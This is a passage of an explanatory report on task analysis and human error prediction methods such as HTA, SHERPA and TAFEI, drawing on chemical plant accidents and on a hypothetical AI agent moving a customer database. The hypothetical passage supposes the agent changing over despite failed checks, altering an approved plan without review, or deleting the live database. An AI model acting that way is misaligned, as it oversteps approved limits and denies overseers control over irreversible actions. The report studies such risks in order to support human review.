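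Most of the operators on Bayer's 2005 team attended for only a few hours each, which probably mattered more than the haste that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board partly blames. The team covered 37 sections of the process in 12 days, at about six hours a day. That is nearly two hours per section, compared with about 42 minutes in the study of the rebuilt Phillips plant. The comparison is rough, because the sections may have differed in size and the Bayer team was also ranking risks. Still, it is hard to see how more time spent on the same questions would have helped.

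Those operators could have told the team that, in their experience, the heater did not bring the solvent up to the temperature the interlock required. Some of them therefore bypassed the interlock during startups, opened the feed valve when the vessel was about five degrees too cold and let the heat of the reaction warm it the rest of the way. The team seems not to have known this.

The 2005 team considered what would happen if an operator opened the feed valve before the vessel was full and hot, and stopped at the interlock. Nobody asked why an operator would do this. That question would have led to the heater, and then to a single habit that both disabled the interlock and broke the written sequence, which the team had counted as two protections.

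A study of the steps could also have found one gap without depending on what operators chose to reveal. The hazard analysis relied on regular sampling of the waste before it entered the residue treater, but the procedure did not require sampling and the piping had no sampling point. A team checking the steps in order against the list of safeguards would have found that the sampling step was missing.

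After the accident, the Board wrote that teams should analyse procedures step by step where a task depends heavily on operators' performance and decisions. Its recommendations to Bayer, repeated in a status summary (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2017), also cover intentional bypassing of safeguards. Intentional bypassing is a useful addition to the guide words because the dangerous action at both plants was a shortcut that had worked before. A team that thinks only of forgetful or careless operators may dismiss such a shortcut as not credible.

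### How much more dangerous is non-routine operation?

The most quoted figure for the share of major accidents that occurred in non-routine operation comes from a compilation of 47 accidents between 1987 and 2010. Bridges and Clark put the share at 66%, and Bridges and Marshall put it at 69% for what they present as the same compilation. The difference is only an accident or two, but no whole number of accidents out of 47 comes to 69% (32 is 68% and 33 is 70%), so the later figure may be a sum of rounded percentages. A more serious weakness is that a consultancy that sells procedural studies compiled the list. Bridges and Marshall also report 70% from a poll of more than 50 clients, which is not a random sample, and cite a range of 60% to 75% for 1970 to 1989 from a 1989 journal article by B. Rasmussen.

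They note that most continuous plants are shut down for 5% of the year or less, and conclude that a major accident is 30 to 50 times more likely during non-routine operation. If 70% of accidents happen in 5% of the time, the relative rate in that time is 0.70 ÷ 0.05, or 14. The other 30% happen in 95% of the time, which gives a relative rate of 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32. Dividing 14 by 0.32 gives a risk per hour about 44 times higher during non-routine operation than during routine operation.

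The result depends heavily on the 5%. The factor falls to 21 if the share of time is 10%, and rises to 114 if it is 2%. Changing the share of accidents from 70% to 66% only lowers it to 37. The 5% also covers only the time plants are shut down, whereas the accidents include those during maintenance on a running plant. Adding the hours of such maintenance would lower the factor. But a plant may be idle for much of a shutdown, so the risk per hour of an actual startup could be higher than the calculation suggests.

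Sources outside the consultancy also report a higher risk, but by a smaller factor. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a 1996 internal memo from Amoco, which then owned the Texas City refinery. The memo drew on 15 years of operations and reported that incidents were 10 times more likely during startup than during normal operation. The Board also cites the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body, which reported in 1995 that incidents were five times as frequent during startup. These figures cover only startup and count incidents of all sizes, and the Board's summary does not make clear whether they are rates per hour. If they are, a tenfold risk during 5% of the time would account for only about a third of all incidents, well short of the consultants' 70%. The largest accidents may be more concentrated in non-routine operation than smaller ones, or the consultants'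 share may be too high. The evidence only narrows the increase in risk to a factor of roughly five to fifty.

Even the low end would justify giving startups more attention than their share of calendar time. But the figures can't show that better reviews would remove the extra risk, because startups would be more dangerous than steady running even if every company studied its procedures well. A fairer test would compare accident rates between companies that do these studies and companies that don't. This should be possible, since Bridges and Marshall estimate that about 20% of the largest chemical, petrochemical and refining companies do them, but they don't make the comparison.

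### What did studies of the steps add?

The available evidence on benefits is a count of what teams found after studying the equipment. Bridges and Bridges (2020), in *Lessons Learned from Scenarios Found during PHA of Startup, Shutdown, and Online*, report results from several plants that their firm or its staff studied. The three described in the most detail are an ethylene plant and a larger olefins plant in Jubail, Saudi Arabia, and the rebuilt Phillips plant in Texas. In the table below, a safety instrumented function is an automatic protection in which a sensor detects a dangerous condition and a controller responds, for example by closing a valve.

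| Plant | Time spent on procedures | What the study of procedures added | Claimed share of total risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene plant, 2019 | 5 of 19 days | 42 of 115 safety-critical recommendations | 80% |
| Olefins plant, 2019 | About 3 weeks of more than 10 | 130 of 282 safety recommendations | 70–80% |
| Phillips polyethylene plant, 1991–92 | 2.5 of 6 weeks | About 15% more safety instrumented functions; 7% of relief valves resized | Not given |

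Operators at the ethylene plant had to pressurise its two refrigeration systems with vapour before letting in liquid refrigerant. If they let in the liquid too soon, the temperature could fall to −40 °C in one system and −89 °C in the other, and the carbon steel becomes brittle below −29 °C. The team found no safeguard against this "out of sequence" error and recommended automatic valves that would stay closed until several instruments had confirmed the pressure. The equipment study had covered the same systems over the previous two weeks or so but had not produced this recommendation.

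The counts are more persuasive because the teams studied the procedures last, so these findings added to those from the equipment. At the ethylene plant, the procedures yielded about eight safety-critical recommendations a day and the rest of the study about five. But only 14 of the 42 recommendations called for new or upgraded protection against high-risk consequences, and many of the others were simple corrections to wording or the order of steps. There was also no second team that spent five more days on the equipment for comparison.

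The claimed shares of risk reduction are much weaker evidence. The consultancy estimated them itself, along with the sums attached to them, about $200 million at the ethylene plant and more than $300 million at the olefins plant. Bridges and Bridges show no calculation for any of these figures. Such estimates normally multiply the chance of an accident by its cost, so a firm that assumes operators make a mistake in as many as one task in ten will calculate a large reduction from almost any safeguard against human error.

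The relief valves at Phillips are the firmest evidence of the three, because another engineer can recalculate whether a valve is large enough for a given flow, which nobody can do for an unexplained percentage of risk. Bridges led that study himself, but OSHA also reviewed the report, particularly its analysis of non-routine operation, before approving it. The 7% is slightly above the 3% to 6% that Bridges and Marshall report across the industry.

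## How is a task broken down into steps that can be reviewed?

When a team splits a procedure into single actions by looking for the verbs, the resulting list shows what to do and roughly in what order, but often not what each action is for, or when to repeat it, skip it or stop. The operators at Texas City had a written limit for the tower level but seem not to have known why.

Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) describes a task as goals, subgoals and operations, with rules for when to do each one, so it records purpose as well as order. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, recounts how he, K. D. Duncan and their colleagues developed it in the 1960s to train process operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. Older time-and-motion methods suited repetitive manual work, but process operators spend much of the day monitoring and deciding. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical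 task analysis*, lists later uses that include interface design, workload assessment and error prediction.

### Goals, operations and feedback

HTA starts from a goal, which is a state of affairs that somebody can check, such as "the new server holds every record", rather than an activity such as "copy the data". The analyst divides the goal into subgoals and divides those again where necessary. The subgoals under each goal should not overlap, and together they should cover all of it.

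The basic unit is the operation, which has a goal, an input, an action and feedback. The input is the situation that calls for the action, and the feedback is the sign that the action has worked. In a standard example, a nail sticks out of a piece of wood (input), so the carpenter hammers it (action) until it is flush (feedback). Annett thinks people often underestimate problems with feedback, partly because they describe tasks as "do x" instead of "achieve state x". That wording makes it easy to assume that anyone who does x will succeed.

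### Sequencing rules

In HTA, the rule that governs the order of subtasks is called a "plan", but this section uses "sequencing rule" to avoid confusion with an agent's plan. Annett's three main types are a fixed order, a choice, and parallel operations. Real tasks also contain loops and conditions. Most of the examples below come from a supermarket checkout analysis that Annett reproduces, and the last comes from a study of a warship's operations room.

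| Sequencing rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed order | The cashier sets up the till, serves customers and closes the till at the end of the shift |
| Choice | The cashier handles cash, a card or a cheque, depending on how the customer wants to pay |
| Loop | The cashier selects an item, finds out how to price it and enters the price, then repeats this while items remain |
| On condition | The cashier cleans the conveyor if something spills |
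| In parallel | The team scans for new submarine threats while it classifies the contacts it already has |

Different rules tend to lead to different errors. People forget steps in a long fixed sequence that they rarely practise. When they have a choice, they may apply the wrong rule, or apply the right rule to the wrong object. Parallel operations can distract or overload them.

The numbers in an HTA show the order in which the analyst described the operations, which may not be the order in which people do them. For example, "Clean the conveyor" is operation 4 in the checkout HTA, but the cashier may do it at any time or never.

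### A database move, as a list and as a hierarchy

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer database to a new server. "Writes" are the changes that the company's application saves to the database.

1. Confirm that the backup can be restored.
2. Stop writes.
3. Copy the data.
4. Compare copy and original.
5. Point the application at the new server.
6. Resume writes.
7. Delete the old database after seven days.

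Every step is sensible, and an approver who had a minute to read the plan would probably accept it. The table below shows the same plan as an HTA. Letters mark the subgoals so that the steps keep their numbers.

| Part of the task | State to reach | Sequencing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task: move the customer database | The application uses the new server, no record is missing, and the old database is gone | Do A, B and C in order, and D when its conditions hold. In parallel with steps 3 to 5, track how long writes have been off; after one hour, return to the old server |
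| A. Secure a way back (step 1) | A test restore has produced a usable database | If the restore fails, make a new backup and repeat. Do not start B until a restore succeeds |
| B. Make a complete copy (steps 2, 3 and 4) | The new server holds every record that the old one held when writes stopped | Do 2, 3 and 4 in order. If the copy differs from the original, repeat from 3. After a second failure, resume writes on the old server and ask a person |
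| C. Change over (steps 5 and 6) | The application reads from and writes to the new server only | Do 5. Do 6 only after a test shows that the application is reading from the new server |
| D. Remove the old database (step 7) | Nobody needs the old database, and it is gone | Do 7 when seven days have passed since step 6, nothing uses the old database, somebody has checked the new one for missing records, and a backup of the new one restores correctly |

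Steps 2, 3 and 4 serve a single purpose. Writes have to stay off until the comparison is over, because any record that a customer adds in the meantime will be missing from the copy. Grouping the steps lets a reviewer ask what happens if the agent misses the whole group. *What is Task Analysis*, a fact sheet from the oil and gas industry body HPOG, lists this among the key advantages of HTA. For example, the agent might find a database with the right name on the new server, left over from an earlier trial, and conclude that somebody has already done the copying. It would then run the application on old data. A reviewer who only considers the agent missing one step at a time could easily overlook this.

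The flat list includes a comparison but no instruction for what to do if it fails. The HTA has a loop for that case, and a limit on the loop.

The biggest difference is at step 7, where the list's only condition is that seven days have passed. The wait is meant to give people time to notice missing records, but it doesn't do that if nobody looks. The old database and the backup from step 1 also lack anything customers have added since the move. If the new server failed on the eighth day, the company could recover only data more than a week old, unless it had backed up the new server.

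A careful reader could have added all of these conditions to the flat list, but drawing up the HTA makes them harder to miss because the analyst has to fill in a goal and a rule for every part. As Annett points out, HTA has no error categories, so analysts need another source, such as the error modes that SHERPA applies to the lowest-level steps.

### When to stop, and what the depth changes

An analyst could keep dividing operations indefinitely. In 1967, Annett and Duncan proposed stopping when the probability of failure multiplied by its cost (*p* × *c*) is acceptably low.

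Suppose that the company accepts an expected loss of up to $100 per step. It puts the chance of a mistake at step 5 at 1 in 50, and the cost at $1,000, since writes are still off and a test would reveal the mistake. The expected loss is $20, so the analyst can stop there. For step 7, it puts the chance of deleting the wrong database at 1 in 1,000 and the cost at $2 million. The expected loss is $2,000, so the analyst divides the step further:

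- 7.1 Check that the conditions hold.
- 7.2 Find the address of the old database.
- 7.3 Delete the database at that address.
- 7.4 Confirm that the application still works.

A reviewer can see a hazard in operation 7.2. The application's settings for "customer database" point to the old server until step 5 and to the new one afterwards, so an agent that looks up the address there a week later will delete the live data. A reviewer looking at step 7 as a whole might well ask what happens if the agent deletes the wrong database, but would find it harder to see why that could happen, or that the agent should record the old address before step 5. Similarly, "compare copy and original" could mean counting the records or comparing their contents, and equal counts would not reveal a corrupted field.

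The example also shows a weakness in the stopping rule. The analyst has to estimate *p* before examining the details that might reveal the estimate is too low. If the settings make the wrong deletion likely, 1 in 1,000 was far too low. Bridges and Clark's rule for choosing a form of procedural HAZOP has the same problem. For a step that nobody can undo, it seems safer to go one level deeper however small *p* appears. Annett cites a 1998 survey by Ainsworth and Marshall in which only half of the task analyses specified a stopping rule.

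A fixed depth is simpler, but it gives too much detail in some places and too little in others. For agents, the obvious fixed depth is the tool call, but what counts as a single step depends on who carries it out. Linköping University's *Hierarchical Task Networks* (2018), a lecture on a related planning technique, gives the example of a flight, which may be one action for a passenger but many for the pilot. An agent could likewise write a script for steps 2 to 6 and run it with one tool call. A reviewer who stopped at tool calls would see a single step and none of the conditions inside it.

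A more detailed breakdown also takes longer to review. At 8.6 minutes per step, the rate in the Phillips study, the seven steps would take about an hour, and a version with 40 operations would take nearly six. *Enhancing the Performance of Safety Critical Task Analysis* (2026), from the British consultancy Human Reliability Associates, describes this trade-off on a five-level scale based on the consultancy's own experience. At the quickest level, a team uses the written procedure in place of a task analysis and considers only a few kinds of failure, such as omissions. At the most thorough level, it considers every relevant failure of every step, and staff rate numerically the factors that make each failure more likely. The right level depends on the task and its risks.

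Human Reliability Associates object to working from the procedure alone because a team that builds the hierarchy with operators begins to learn how they really do the job. Bridges and Clark start from a corrected procedure and include operators, so the two consultancies may disagree less than it seems. Neither compares the results of the two approaches. An agent moving a database for the first time has no established practice to ask about, and logs of similar moves are probably the closest substitute.

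### What the hierarchy leaves out

Annett compares a hierarchical task analysis (HTA) to a recipe, where the result also depends on the kitchen and the cook. The analyst therefore has to describe the working environment and the operator separately. For a database move, the most important information an HTA leaves out is the state of the system: which server the application uses, whether writes are on, and which database has the latest records.

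In Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI), the analyst draws the machine's states alongside the hierarchical task analysis and considers every possible move from one state to another. A move is "legal" if it belongs to error-free use, "illegal" if a person can make it but it doesn't lead to the desired outcome, and "impossible" if nobody can make it. Stanton and Baber's *Error by design* demonstrates the method on a vending machine.

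In the database plan, resuming writes is legal after step 5 but not after step 3, when the application still uses the old server and new records would be missing from the copy. The command may be identical in both cases, so a reviewer has to know the state to judge it. Returning to the old database is impossible after step 7.

### Do shared hierarchies help people work with agents?

*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) uses Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup. The agents learned by trial and error and did not use language models. One part of each agent chose a subtask that a person would recognise, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carried out the movements.

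These agents scored at least 18% more than comparable agents without the hierarchy when they played with people. In two comparisons, with 47 and 24 participants, people preferred the hierarchical agents in 58% and 65% of cases. The difference in scores was much larger when each agent played with a copy of itself in kitchens with two tiles swapped, averaging 112 against 11 in one comparison and 127 against 9 in the other. The designers of the hierarchy also marked the target locations for each subtask and gave extra rewards for efficient movement during training, so the hierarchy was not the only difference between the agents.

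Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, had the language model GPT-4o divide tasks in a way modelled on HTA. At each point in the hierarchy, the system decided whether to act itself or call on the person, for example when a decision needed human authorisation. They report that 32 people planning trips or outlining stories performed better with this system than with an ordinary assistant, and perceived less workload on the kind of task where AI has the advantage. Both versions used the same model and differed only in whether the system could call on the person, so the results concern the division of work between person and system more than the value of the hierarchy.

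Neither study asked people to find a dangerous step before an agent acted. The results make it plausible that people and agents can work from the same subtasks, but they are not evidence that an HTA improves review.

### Replanning after approval

The Overcooked agents chose their subtask again at every time step. Agents with written plans can also change them, so an agent may not execute the hierarchy that a person approved. In *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025), a language model redistributes tasks among robots in response to events. In *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026), the hierarchy of managers and workers stays fixed during a mission, but the active plan and the assignments can change. A person who approves that hierarchy therefore approves who supervises whom, but not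 everything the workers will do.

Suppose the comparison at step 4 fails twice. If the agent has only the flat list, it has to decide for itself what to do. It might copy the faulty tables again, which is probably harmless, or it might change over anyway and plan to repair the data later. With the HTA, the approver has already agreed that the agent should resume writes on the old server and ask a person.

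This suggests that the agent needs new approval if it adds, removes or reorders operations, or relaxes a condition, because nobody has reviewed the result. It can repeat a loop or take a branch that is already in the hierarchy without new approval, since the person has approved those steps. This test is less reliable if the agent applies it to its own changes, because an agent that misunderstands the purpose of a step may consider a dangerous change trivial.

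The hierarchy also needs a rule for when to abandon the task. The robot system that redistributes tasks replans to complete the task after a failure, and its developers leave reasoning about unrecoverable failures to future work. When moving a database, the safest outcome is often to abandon the move and return to the old server, but an agent that replans only to finish the task may never consider this option.

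A more detailed HTA is harder to keep current when the agent changes its plan. If the HTA stops at subgoals A to D, it will stay valid through most changes of method, but a reviewer will miss the confusion over addresses in step 7. If it lists every command, it will be out of date as soon as one command fails and the agent tries another. A reasonable compromise is to keep most of the hierarchy shallow, describe step 7 in detail, and require new approval for any change to that step. The seven-day wait gives a person time to review the deletion again, using the addresses and backups that exist then.

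## How do SHERPA and similar methods predict errors at each step?

An HTA shows what each step is for and when to do it, but not how the step could fail. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) adds a fixed list of error modes, which are observable ways a step can fail. For each lowest-level step of an HTA, the analyst decides what type of activity it is and considers only the error modes for that type.

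D. E. Embrey presented SHERPA at a 1986 conference on nuclear power and intended it for power stations, refineries and similar plants. Analysts later applied it to ticket machines and car radios, and Human Reliability's *Predicting and Preventing Human Error* (2025) recommends it to makers of medical devices. According to Salmon, Stanton and Walker (2003) in *Human Factors Design Methods Review*, the original version also named the psychological mechanism behind each error. Later versions dropped this, so a SHERPA table now lists possible errors without explaining why they might occur.

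### The procedure

SHERPA has 24 error modes in five groups.

| Type of step | Example | Error modes |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pressing a button | A1 too long or too short; A2 at the wrong time; A3 in the wrong direction; A4 too much or too little; A5 misaligned; A6 right action on the wrong object; A7 wrong action on the right object; A8 left out; A9 incomplete; A10 wrong action on the wrong object |
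| Checking | Making sure that a valve is closed | C1 left out; C2 incomplete; C3 right check on the wrong object; C4 wrong check on the right object; C5 at the wrong time; C6 wrong check on the wrong object |
| Retrieval | Reading a value from a screen or manual | R1 information not obtained; R2 wrong information obtained; R3 information incomplete |
| Communication | Telling a colleague something | I1 nothing communicated; I2 wrong information communicated; I3 communication incomplete |
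| Selection | Choosing one of several options | S1 no choice made; S2 wrong choice made |

For each lowest-level step, the analyst does the following:

1. Classify the step as one of the five types.
2. Go through the error modes for that type, keep those that an expert on the task considers credible, and describe the form that each would take.
3. Write down the consequence of each error.
4. Find a later step at which the person could recover from the error, or write "none".
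5. Rate the probability as low if nobody has known the error to happen, medium if it has happened before, and high if it happens often.
6. Mark the error as critical if it would lead to a serious incident, which the analyst has to define before starting.
7. Propose changes to equipment, training, procedures or the organisation, and judge whether each would work, is worth its cost, is practicable and would be acceptable to users.

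The probability rating depends on past experience of the task. If a company has never moved a database before, every error in the plan is rated "low" only because nobody has seen it happen, and a reviewer could easily misread that as "unlikely".

Classifying the step first gives the analyst fewer and more specific prompts. In the plan for moving a customer database, operation 7.2 was "find the address of the old database". This is a retrieval step, so the analyst considers only three error modes. One of them, R2, points directly to the hazard that the agent gets the address of the live database. If the analyst had not divided step 7, it would count as an action, and none of the ten action modes would prompt the analyst to check the lookup.

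### Programming a video recorder

Salmon and colleagues give a full SHERPA table for setting a videocassette recorder to record a television programme, a task with 17 lowest-level steps. Four of the errors in the table are listed below.

| Step and type | Error | Consequence | Recovery | Probability | Critical | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Insert cassette (action) | A8: the user does not insert one | The machine cannot record | At task 3 | Low | No | A prompt on the screen |
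| 1.3 Insert cassette (action) | A3: the user inserts it the wrong way round | Damage to the machine | Immediate | Low | Yes | A stronger mechanism |
| 1.2 Check clock (checking) | C1: the user does not check it | The clock may be wrong | None | Low | Yes | A clock that sets itself by radio |
| 4.1.1 Press "channel up" (action) | A8: the user does not press it | The wrong channel | None | Medium | Yes | A keypad for entering the channel number |

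A user who forgets the cassette can still correct this at task 3, when preparing the machine for programming. But no later step lets them recover from forgetting to check the clock, so they could do everything else correctly and still record the wrong hour.

The recovery column shows whether the user can correct the action, not whether the harm can be undone. Someone who puts the cassette in the wrong way round can take it out immediately, but the machine may already be damaged. For a step such as deleting a database, a reviewer would need to record both.

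The clock also shows why error modes for checks are useful. No earlier step in this task sets the clock, so a team that mechanically followed Bridges and Clark's rule of skipping checks would miss one of the errors with no recovery.

The remedies are mostly sensible, and several remove a step. However, an analyst who starts from a list of steps tends to improve those steps, and Salmon and colleagues point out that the analysis does not lead to radically different designs, such as one that removes the need to program the machine.

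### When is an error credible?

Applying all 24 error modes to all 17 steps would give 408 combinations. The table classifies 13 steps as actions, two as communication, one as a check and one as a selection, which reduces the number to (13 × 10) + (2 × 3) + 6 + 2 = 144. The analyst then kept only the errors judged credible, which left 21 in the final table.

Twelve of the 21 errors in the table are omitted actions (A8). The table lists failing to press "channel up" but not pressing it once too often (A4), which also selects the wrong channel and seems at least as easy to do. It also doesn't list pressing the wrong button (A6) at any step. A reader cannot tell whether the analyst judged these errors not credible, treated them as covered by other entries, or did not think of them. A HAZOP recorded by exception has the same problem.

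"Credible" can also be read as either "possible" or "likely". SHERPA rates probability separately, so at this stage the analyst should reject only errors that could not happen. Rejecting errors that seem unlikely would remove rare but disastrous ones before anyone has written down their consequences. At Texas City, an analyst might have rejected deliberate overfilling because it seemed unlikely.

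Stanton and Baber compare the analyst's judgement to signal detection, in which an observer picks out real signals from noise. An observer who accepts weaker evidence catches more signals but also raises more false alarms. Stanton and Baber find that novices using SHERPA tend to be overcautious and predict many errors that never happen, and they worry that too many false alarms could ruin the method's credibility. They also argue that an analyst needs to know both the task and the method to judge well.

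The analogy suggests that the threshold for keeping an error should depend on how serious it would be to miss it. If the analyst misses an error in pressing "channel up", someone might miss a television programme, so the analyst can be strict about which errors to keep. For a step that nobody can undo, it makes more sense to keep every physically possible error and give a reason for each one rejected. This takes longer, but such steps are usually a small part of a plan.

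### Methods with other prompts

The Human Error Template (HET) is a simpler checklist for aircraft flight decks. The analyst applies the same 12 error modes to every step, without classifying the step first. In 1996 the US Federal Aviation Administration criticised the design of modern flight decks and recommended that certification should include an evaluation of the errors they might induce. A consortium called ErrorPred developed HET in response. To arrive at the 12 modes, its members compared error modes from existing methods with case studies of pilot error and with errors that pilots reported in a questionnaire about landing an Airbus A320.

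Human Error HAZOP is closer to the procedural HAZOP described earlier. A team applies Whalley's ten guide words from 1988 to the lowest-level steps of an HTA. Salmon and colleagues recommend that the team include human factors and human reliability specialists as well as engineers and operators.

The following table matches the prompts by meaning. The match is approximate, and for SHERPA it covers mainly the action errors.

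| What goes wrong | SHERPA | HET | Human Error HAZOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step is left out | A8 | Fail to execute | Not done |
| Only part of it is done | A9 | Task execution incomplete | Part of |
| Too much or too little | A4, or A1 for duration | Too much; too little | More than; less than |
| Too early or too late | A2 | Too early; too late | Sooner than; later than |
| In the wrong order | A2 | Too early; too late | Mis-ordered |
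| In the wrong direction | A3 | Wrong direction | Other than |
| On the wrong object | A6 | Wrong interface element | Other than |
| The wrong action | A7 | Wrong task executed | Other than |
| Done more than once | No separate mode | Task repeated | Repeated |
| Something extra happens | No separate mode | Other | As well as |
| The person misreads something | R2 | Misread information | No separate guide word |

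Whalley's list has "later than" as well as "mis-ordered", so it covers steps done late, which Bridges and Clark's guide words miss. Whalley's list and HET also have a prompt for repetition. A SHERPA analyst could classify a repeated action as "too much", but would have to think of it unprompted. SHERPA covers checks in more detail than HET and Human Error HAZOP, which treat them like any other step.

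One step in the A320 example is to turn a knob to reduce the airspeed to 150 knots. Using HET, the analyst found four credible errors: turning the knob the wrong way, turning it too far, not turning it far enough, and turning the heading knob instead, which changes the aircraft's course. HET has the analyst rate the likelihood and criticality of each error as low, medium or high. The part of the interface involved fails the assessment only if both ratings are high. This rule gives a clear decision, but it passes a control even if an error with it could destroy the aircraft, as long as the analyst rates the likelihood of that error as medium.

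The Human Error HAZOP example covers part of the same landing. The team applies "mis-ordered" to the airspeed check and considers a pilot who checks only after changing the flaps, when the aircraft may be too fast for the new setting. It proposes flaps that the pilot can set only at safe speeds. The causes it lists are less useful, because "pilot inadequacy" appears in seven of the nine rows and explains no more than "operator error" does. The review *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* argues that the whole field must look beyond individual error to system failures.

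Barry Kirwan's Human Error Identification in Systems Tool (HEIST) does offer causes. It has eight tables of questions for different stages of a task:

- detecting that something needs attention
- collecting data
- identifying the state of the system
- interpreting it
- evaluating it
- choosing a goal
- choosing a procedure
- carrying out the procedure

The analyst decides which stages a step belongs to and answers the questions in those tables. One question is whether an operator could lose their place in a procedure or forget an item. The table links this to an omission, to causes such as interruption and memory failure, and to remedies such as building checks into the procedure.

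HEIST covers some of the thinking that comes before an action, such as misjudging the state of a plant and choosing the wrong procedure, but it is slow to apply. In a 2003 study by Marshall and colleagues, people took an average of 62 minutes to apply HET, using an HTA with 32 lowest-level steps, and 110 minutes to apply HEIST. Salmon and colleagues also find many of the HEIST questions repetitive and the remedies, such as "ergonomic design of equipment", too general to be useful.

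### Crossing actions with machine states

In all these methods, the analyst starts from a step and asks how it could go wrong. Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI), which the database plan illustrated earlier, instead has the analyst start from the machine's state and ask what a person could do next. The analyst then makes a matrix with current states as rows and next states as columns, and marks each move as legal, illegal or impossible.

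Salmon and colleagues demonstrate this with a kettle that doesn't switch itself off. In the matrix below, a dash marks an impossible move, and "off" means switched off after boiling.

| From ↓ to → | Filled | On | Heating | Boiling | Off | Pouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Empty** | Legal | Illegal: switch on an empty kettle | – | – | – | Illegal: pour from an empty kettle |
| **Filled** | – | Legal | – | – | – | Illegal: pour cold water |
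| **On** | | – | Legal | – | – | Illegal: pour before it boils |
| **Heating** | | | | Legal | – | Illegal: pour before it boils |
| **Boiling** | | | | Illegal: leave it boiling | Legal | Illegal: pour before switching it off |
| **Off** | | | | | | Legal |

The legal moves run diagonally across the matrix, from an empty kettle to pouring. Two of them happen without the user doing anything, when the kettle starts to heat and when it boils. Pouring is legal from only one of the six states, although the hand moves the same way every time. The matrix can also show an omission, such as leaving the kettle boiling, where the state doesn't change when it should.

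The aim is to make illegal moves impossible. An automatic cut-off would prevent two of the seven errors: leaving the kettle boiling and pouring before switching it off. Such a device is usually more reliable than telling people to be careful, unless they have a reason to bypass it, as operators did at the Bayer plant.

Most of the blank cells represent moves back to an earlier state, which the published matrix leaves out. For example, switching the kettle off too soon returns it to "filled". These moves hardly matter for a kettle, but a matrix for the database plan would need them because that plan's most important safeguard is the ability to return to the old server.

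The TAFEI analyst only has to decide whether a move between states is possible and whether anyone wants it, not whether an error is credible. Stanton and Baber think this is why novices raise fewer false alarms with TAFEI than with SHERPA. But the analyst still has to choose which states to include. The kettle example has no "overfilled" state, so the matrix cannot show the danger of boiling water spilling over.

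An analysis of the same video recorder shows how the two methods complement each other. Using TAFEI, the analyst found 13 illegal moves, which fall into six types of error. One of these, accidentally switching the machine off during programming, isn't in the SHERPA table because no step in the task involves switching it off. But the analyst missed the unchecked clock with TAFEI, because looking at a clock doesn't change the machine's state. The analyst could have found that error only by including "clock wrong" as a state.

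A state model also takes more work to build. The number of cells is the square of the number of states, so a matrix with seven states has 49 cells and one with 20 has 400. Kirwan warned that the diagrams and matrices soon become unwieldy even for moderately complex systems. Researchers who wanted to use TAFEI to study pilot error found that no state diagrams existed for Boeing and Airbus aircraft. Salmon and colleagues suggest limiting the analysis to one goal at a time and adding detail level by level. For the database move, a reviewer could start with three facts that determine whether a command is safe: which server the application uses, whether writes are on, and whether the copy is complete. If each has two values, there are eight states and 64 cells, many of which the reviewer can rule out immediately.

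## Do analysts agree, and do the predicted errors occur?

A SHERPA analyst has to judge which errors are credible at each step, so two people with the same task analysis can produce different lists. A list is also of little use unless people make the errors on it. Researchers have tested this mostly by having students predict the errors in a task and comparing their predictions with errors that observers saw or users reported.

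### Scoring a prediction

The researcher starts from a list of possible errors and sorts them into four groups. A hit is an error that the analyst predicted and that occurred. A miss occurred without being on the analyst's list. A false alarm was on the list but did not occur, and a correct rejection was neither predicted nor observed. Counting only hits would reward an analyst who predicts everything, so researchers combine all four counts in a sensitivity index:

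Sensitivity index = [ hits ÷ (hits + misses) + 1 − false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections) ] ÷ 2

The hit rate is the share of real errors that the analyst predicted. The false alarm rate is the share that the analyst predicted among possible errors that did not occur.

In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, a study of airline pilots by Harris, Stanton and colleagues, one analyst had 71 hits, 32 misses, 66 false alarms and 203 correct rejections. The hit rate is 71 ÷ 103, or 0.69, and the false alarm rate is 66 ÷ 269, or 0.25. The index is (0.69 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.72.

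The index runs from 0 to 1, but guessing scores 0.5 on average, so a score of 0.72 is a little less than halfway from guessing to perfect prediction. An analyst who predicts every possible error has a hit rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 1, which gives an index of 0.5. Predicting nothing also gives 0.5, and so, on average, does tossing a coin for each error.

The index also depends on how many errors the researcher considers possible. Stanton and Baber calculate correct rejections by subtracting the other three counts from a theoretical maximum. Adding 300 far-fetched errors to the list in the example would raise the index to 0.79, even if the analyst's predictions stayed the same. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one study than between studies.

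### Buying a chocolate bar

Stanton and Baber asked three groups of 36 students to predict the errors people would make when buying a 24p chocolate bar from a vending machine with a 50p coin. All the students had a two-hour lecture and video on human error. One group then relied on its own judgement and a general classification of errors. The other two had another hour of training, one in SHERPA and the other in TAFEI, the method based on machine states. Observers secretly watched 75 purchases and saw nine types of error.

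Students using either method predicted more of the nine errors than students relying on judgement. The SHERPA group had more hits than the TAFEI group but also more false alarms. Stanton and Baber attribute the improvement over judgement to the methods' structure. However, the SHERPA and TAFEI groups also received a finished HTA, which the third group apparently did not. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the task broken down into steps, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of the error modes.

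Practice made little difference to the index. In 1998 Stanton and Stevenage reported mean SHERPA scores of 0.76, 0.74 and 0.73 over three trials. Stanton and Baber describe what appears to be the same experiment, in which 25 students analysed the vending machine three times. The index, if anything, fell slightly, although Harris and colleagues cite the 1998 work as evidence that analysts improve with practice.

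Experts may do better. Stanton and Baber summarise an earlier study of London Underground ticket machines, in which an expert using SHERPA predicted 12 types of error. Observers saw nine of them in more than 300 purchases. The TAFEI analysis predicted ten types, and all ten occurred. But the study had only two analysts, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

### Landing an airliner

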